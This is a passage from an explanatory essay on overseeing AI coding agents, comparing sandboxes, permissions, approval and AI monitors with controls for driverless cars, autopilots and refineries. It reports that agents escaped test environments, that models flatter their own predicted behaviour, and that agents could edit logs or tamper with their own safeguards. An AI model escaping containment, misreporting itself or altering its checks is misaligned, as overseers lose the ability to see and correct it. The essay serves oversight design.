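The city also had no quick way to move the boundary. At 5.32 and 5.37 p.m., dispatchers sent messages telling the companies to avoid a fire on Grant Avenue, but at 5.43 they were calling about a Waymo car blocking the street. The following April, California approved new rules that let local officials use electronic boundaries to limit access to an area during an emergency, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports. The rules give the people who know about the emergency a control action, provided the cars receive the boundary and can still get out of the way.

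### Restrictions on a coding agent

The company that uses the coding agent can't confine it to a set of streets, but it has other restrictions available:

- **Allowed tools.** The program that runs the model carries out only the commands on a list, such as reading a file or running the tests.
- **Permissions.** The agent's account lacks certain rights, so the database refuses a deletion whatever the agent sends.
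- **Isolated environments.** The agent works on a copy of the code inside a closed-off machine, often called a sandbox, with little or no access to the internet.
- **Human approval.** The program holds some commands back until a person agrees to them.

In one respect, permissions are better than a self-driving car's operating limits, because conventional software can check every time whether an account is allowed to delete a table, while a car has to recognise snow and may get it wrong. Like the drone's boundary check, a correctly set permission works whatever the agent attempts.

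An agent's operating domain is hard to specify, partly because nobody has a scale for the text it reads. An engineer testing a car, by comparison, can vary the rain from none to heavy. A customer's request, an error message or a comment in somebody else's code may change what the agent does, and a web page may contain instructions that an attacker put there. A monitor can check that all of these are valid text, but the deployer learns almost nothing from that about whether the agent has seen anything like them before.

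Whether an action is hazardous may also depend on what the instruction means. If a manager asks the agent to delete the test accounts, the agent might include a customer whose surname is Test. The agent has permission to delete accounts, and it sends the database the same kind of command whether an account is fake or real. A car's map doesn't have this problem, because a street is inside or outside the boundary regardless of what the passenger intended.

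An agent's own actions can also change the boundary of its domain, whereas a car can cross the boundary but can't easily move it. An agent can write a program that later runs on another machine with more permissions than the agent has. It may find a password in a file it was allowed to read. It may also combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence, such as reading the customer list and then sending an email. With 20 permitted tools, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten steps, without counting differences in what the agent writes at each step. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left the test environments meant to contain them.

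Human approval could fill some of these gaps, because a person can consider what a command means. But at 20 seconds each, approving 10,000 commands a day would take seven people working eight-hour days, and their attention would probably lapse over so many. If only 1 per cent of commands needed approval, one reviewer could handle them in about half an hour. The company would then need a detector to pick out the commands that leave the operating domain, and that detector would have to recognise harmful meanings.

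### A domain for general AI

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending operating domains from vehicles to general AI systems in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Engineers assess a system's risks in a particular use, but a general-purpose model can be used for tutoring, programming or medical advice, so it has no definite list of hazards. Khlaaf wants developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, then identify the hazards and set the safety requirements within that domain.

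For the coding agent, a domain might read "repair faults in the online shop's code, on a copy, without customer data, and with a person's approval before release". This would help a tester decide what to test and make clear that evidence from repairing the shop's code doesn't cover the payroll system. If the company gave the agent a new job, the change would be visible, and somebody would have to ask for new evidence.

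A written domain still has to be enforced. Conventional software can enforce "on a copy" and "without customer data", but not "repair faults", because a harmful change can look like a repair. Khlaaf's proposal also has a commercial problem, since companies buy general agents to do tasks nobody listed in advance. An engineer could reasonably reply that nobody can assess the safety of a system without being able to list its uses.

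### The two networks compared

| | Driving network | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the domain can list | Streets, weather, light and speeds | Tools, files, accounts and network addresses |
| What it leaves out | Unforeseen objects and events on permitted streets | What requests and documents mean |
| How tests can cover it | Scenario by scenario, over measurable ranges | By sample tasks, with no agreed ranges for text |
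| Detecting an exit | Reliable for position, less so for weather and novelty | Reliable for forbidden commands, poor for permitted commands with harmful effects |
| Effect of its own actions on the boundary | It can cross the boundary but hardly change it | It may gain new access or write programs that run elsewhere |
| Safe state | Pulling over, unless the place is dangerous or too many cars stop together | Pausing, unless a half-finished change has left a system broken |
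| Time to respond | Often seconds | As long as the deployer makes the agent wait |

The agent is easier to stop safely, and its deployer has time to act, but it is harder to detect which steps need a pause. She could avoid this problem by narrowing the domain until every permitted action is harmless in every context. An agent that only suggests spelling corrections in a company's manuals comes close. An agent that writes code does not, because other people will run what it writes, and permission to write code covers both good and bad code.

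## Whether one person has to hold the model

Several people control the coding agent. One engineer sets its permissions, another reviews its changes, and a manager decides which jobs it may do. The company as a whole might have an adequate process model of the agent even if no single employee does.

Leveson's account allows for this. In Leveson's example of an oil refinery, the manager may need to know the condition of the safety equipment, how well the staff are trained and whether they follow the safety requirements. The chief executive of the company that owns the refinery needs much less detail about it, but a broader view of safety across everything the company owns. Each model suits different decisions. The manager can delay a restart until somebody mends a valve. The chief executive can move maintenance money between sites, and needs to compare the sites to do that, but doesn't need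 to know about the valve.

An organisation can therefore divide the work of telling states apart, so no one person has to distinguish them all. But whenever two states require different actions, someone who can take the right action must be able to tell them apart in time.

### How a shared model fails

People who share a process model also need to know what the others are doing. Leveson describes the loss of a Titan rocket and the Milstar satellite it was carrying. Somebody had made a typing error in the data the rocket's computer used to steer. Nobody tested the software with the real data because the developers had a wrong model of their own testing process, in which each group thought another group was doing it.

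An organisation can also have information that doesn't reach the people who need it. Before the explosion at Moerdijk, the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, but the analysts at Moerdijk still believed that it could not react. Leveson asks whether the company had left the earlier incidents out of its safety records or whether the analysts had not looked. She adds that managers seemed to rely on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the information or training to do so.

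People rely on some information that isn't in any official channel. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) describes a copilot who watches how the pilot's hands move the controls instead of looking at the instruments. If engineers replace the linked controls with electronic ones that barely move, the copilot loses this source of information, and the engineers may not know that anyone used it. A software company could make the same mistake when it gives a colleague's job to an agent. A reviewer who used to hear the colleague hesitate over a risky change may get only a confident summary from the agent.

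A warning can also get lost at each handover. If four people in turn each pass it on correctly 90 per cent of the time, it arrives intact about 66 per cent of the time.

### What pilots knew about autopilots

Airline pilots have often had poor models of their autopilots. An autopilot has modes, such as one for holding an altitude and one for climbing to a new altitude, and it responds differently in each. Palmer, a NASA researcher, worked on "mode confusion", in which the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. Rosenkrans (2008) quotes a broader definition that also covers crews who know the mode but don't fully understand what the autopilot does in it. So a crew's process model can be wrong about the autopilot's current state or about how it works.

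One common surprise is that the autopilot climbs past the altitude where the pilot set it to level off. As New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* explains, this happens when the autopilot moves into a mode that doesn't monitor the altitude, which makes it drop the target. Crews often find out only when another alarm sounds.

Rushby used a computer to look for such surprises. He described both the autopilot and the pilot's expectations as lists of states, with rules for moving between them. A program then ran both through the possible sequences of events and reported any sequence after which they disagreed. In the altitude example, the two agree when the pilot enters 5,000 feet. When the autopilot changes mode, its state becomes "will keep climbing", but the pilot's state is still "will level off at 5,000 feet", so the program reports a conflict.

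Nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly, so researchers reconstruct it from interviews, observation or training manuals. Even a rough reconstruction can be useful, because the purpose is to find possible conflicts, not to prove that none exist. In one study, a program found the same sequence of events that had led a real crew to overshoot their altitude. The researchers then used their model to test changes to the procedures and the autopilot's logic.

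Rushby thought most of the reported surprises came from badly designed automation that no plausible mental model could have tracked, not from one pilot's odd misunderstanding. If so, training can achieve only so much, and it is better to change the automation until a simple expectation about it is true. In 2006 it was still unclear what the airlines had achieved, and the US government and the industry set up a committee to assess it. According to Rosenkrans, the committee's tasks included examining how well efforts to improve pilots' awareness of modes had worked.

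Airlines fly very safely with crews whose models of the autopilot have gaps, which counts against the strictest form of the pessimist's argument. But this offers little reassurance to people who oversee a neural network. Professional pilots had trouble with a machine whose designers had written down every mode, and Rushby's method depends on having that list. No such list exists for a neural network, but its developers can still use the same remedy of making a simple expectation true, for example by blocking the coding agent from deleting anything without approval.

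### Who controls the agents at an AI company

The companies that develop the most advanced models also use them to write their own code. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) asked whether the published rules for this work describe complete control loops. No company publishes a single document that sets out who controls what, so the researchers wrote one for an imaginary typical developer, using the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and the laws of California and the European Union.

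They then listed the control relationships in 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, the process it acts on and the feedback that comes back. Where the documents did not mention one of these, they recorded it as absent and did not guess. Four control actions had no named controller, no feedback channel and no process model:

- **Access.** Somebody has to decide what the model may reach inside the company, and keep that policy up to date.
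- **Catastrophic risk.** Somebody has to assess the risk from internal use and write the quarterly summaries that California requires.
- **Restriction.** Somebody needs the authority to pause the model, limit it or send its work elsewhere.
- **Incidents.** Somebody has to report them.

The documents also named an official who could let staff use a model before its full audit, but nobody who could narrow its use. They gave much more detail on the technical barriers, such as sandboxes, than on who writes and revises the rules behind them.

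These are gaps in what the companies publish, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that the missing controllers may exist internally. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that somebody there can at least stop a release. Other analysts might draw the control structure differently. The researchers also used language models to help read the documents and suggest scenarios, which may have affected what they noticed. Even so, an outsider can't check a process model if nobody will say who holds it.

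The paper also considers how controls could weaken even when everyone does their job. A team might grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the number of changes grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but together they loosen all the safeguards at once, and each person may still assume that the other safeguards are as strict as before. A new model can also create a sudden gap if the monitors are still set up for the old one. Carlucci and colleagues inferred these patterns from public documents and have not observed them in practice. They recommend that companies help auditors check for these patterns by giving them regular figures, such as the number and age of exceptions and the time between an alarm and a response.

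### Letting a machine hold the model

The same companies already leave part of the process model to machines. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that an AI monitor reads about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding agents' traffic, with a delay of up to half an hour, and Anthropic has described a system in which AI filters and summarises the activity and people review about 30 summaries a week. A coding agent that runs 10,000 commands spread evenly over a day runs about 200 in half an hour. The person overseeing the agent therefore knows it mainly through another model's delayed account.

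Such an arrangement could work well, because a machine can track more than a person can. In 2005 an explosion destroyed a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City after liquid had been building up in it for hours. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) point out in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* that very few plants have a computer that compares what flows into a unit with what flows out, so operators usually have to watch the trends and do the sum in their heads. If 100 tonnes an hour flow in and 60 flow out, a program can show that the unit is gaining 40 tonnes an hour, without the operator having to keep track.

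But the operator then needs a model of the program as well as the plant. Leveson and Stephanopoulos write that wrong mental models of automated controllers have caused a significant number of accidents and near misses in the chemical industry. They also argue that software can be safety-critical even if it only gives advice, because people act on the advice.

This second model is easy to acquire for a program that subtracts one flow from another, but much harder if the reporting machine is itself a neural network. The engineer who reviews the coding agent would need to know when its reports are wrong. She could use a third network to check the reporting machine, but then she would need a model of that network too. This regress ends only when she reaches a machine simple enough to understand, or a report she can check for herself.

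Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Somebody looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 may have to try 24 primes to find them. But if a machine gives the answer as 89 and 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication, without understanding or trusting the machine. Similarly, a reporter might warn the engineer that a change to the code will delete a customer's record if the country field is empty. She might never have thought of this herself, but she can test it on a copy in a minute.

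This helps much less when the report is that nothing is wrong. No single test can confirm that a change is harmless in every case. A verification tool could, but only if somebody has stated exactly what "harmless" means. Otherwise the engineer has to rely on samples. If the reporter clears 1,000 changes and she examines 60 of them at random without finding a fault, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 per cent on the share that are faulty, so there could still be 50 faulty changes.

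She also has to check independently. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to look for what it describes. They expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. A company could reduce the effect by having her read the code before the explanation.

### Asking a model about itself

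The simplest reporter would be the agent itself, if it could predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on 12 versions of language models from six developers, using nine sets of tests that covered behaviour such as cheating, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who is wrong. They measured how often each model did these things in various conditions, for example how often it gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. The table gives the correlations between the predicted and measured rates.

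| Information provided | The model's predictions about itself | A comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, when the same model predicted AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, when a separate model read the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, from other models' predictions about themselves, averaged |

In every row, the comparison did better than the model's own account of itself. The last row slightly favours the comparison, because averaging several predictions reduces random error. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared individual predictions, and found that a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the answers contained almost no information specific to itself. They suggest that models have learned a general picture of how AI assistants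 behave and repeat it when asked about themselves.

The models' predictions about themselves were also too favourable. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a mistaken user on any subject, although it sometimes did. The most advanced models tested were no better at describing themselves, though the results don't rule out a small improvement.

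Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour being predicted, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training. That makes this kind of feedback awkward for a controller to use.

The average measured behaviour of other models often predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own predictions did. The correlation between that average and the model's actual behaviour was 0.53. This would help an engineer with a new agent whose competitors have already been tested. But the average failed to predict whether agents break the policies they have been given, where models differ greatly from one another. The correlation there was −0.09, and for the models' own unaided predictions it was 0.01. Policy-breaking is the behaviour that matters most in a coding agent, and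 the engineer would have to measure it directly.

The shared picture also weakens the case for asking several models instead of one. If they have all learned the same ideas about AI assistants, they may all agree and still be wrong about this agent.

### Asking what a model believes about the case

Questions about the situation work better than questions about the model's character. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases of each of three problems: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, which player is the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others calling for a decision that depended on it.

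They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as how strongly the model believes that, say, the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

where P is the chance that the model decides "yes", and α and β describe how it responds to that question. With α = 0 and β = 3, a belief of 0.5 gives an even chance of "yes", and a belief of 0.7 gives a chance of about 93 per cent. To test the idea, they estimated z from some of a model's answers and predicted the others.

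For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They remained accurate when the researchers described the decision in a way they had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was described as a bet. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

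So on this measure, models became easier to predict as they became more capable, the opposite of what Yampolskiy's argument suggests. But Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions about questions with two possible answers, while a coding agent makes long chains of decisions about questions nobody has listed. The models also had no incentive to hide their beliefs, and a coherent model with such an incentive could mislead its overseer consistently.

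The two studies are consistent if a model, while answering, has access to its beliefs about a particular case but not to its general habits. An engineer would then learn little by asking her agent whether it is careful with customer data. She might learn more by asking how likely it is that a copy of this table exists. If the agent answers "60 per cent" and its instructions are to delete the table only when it is 99 per cent sure a copy exists, she can predict that it will not delete the table. She can also check the answer by looking for the copy.

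She should ask the agent doing the work, not a fresh copy. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the models' stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning they had followed. Two copies with identical weights can therefore hold different beliefs by the time they act.

### When the process acts on its controllers

Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can in principle act on every level of the organisation meant to control it. If it can edit the logs, it can change what its deployer sees. If a company uses it to draft policy or lobby officials, it can affect the rules that bind the company. And if it takes over research jobs, fewer people are left who might notice a problem and object.

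An agent can change its controllers' process model without having a hostile aim or deceiving anyone. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent writes code, the company adopts it, and the agent reads that code as background for its next task. Over months, more and more of the tests and documentation reflect the agent's judgement. Any systematic bias in that judgement can get into the tests meant to detect it and into the reviewers' idea of normal code.

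A deliberate attempt would be harder to deal with. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards and might try to change them. In addition to the controller's usual model of the process, the process may therefore have a model of the controller, which it may use.

Sharing the model among several people protects a company against one person's mistake, but only if they get their information from independent sources. If the reviewer reads the agent's explanation, the manager reads a summary of the review and the regulator reads the company's report, an error in the explanation can reach all three. The company can keep some sources out of the agent's control, such as a log that the agent's account can't edit and tests written by people who haven't seen the agent's code. It also needs people with the time and authority to act on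 this information, and every job it hands over to agents leaves it with fewer such people.
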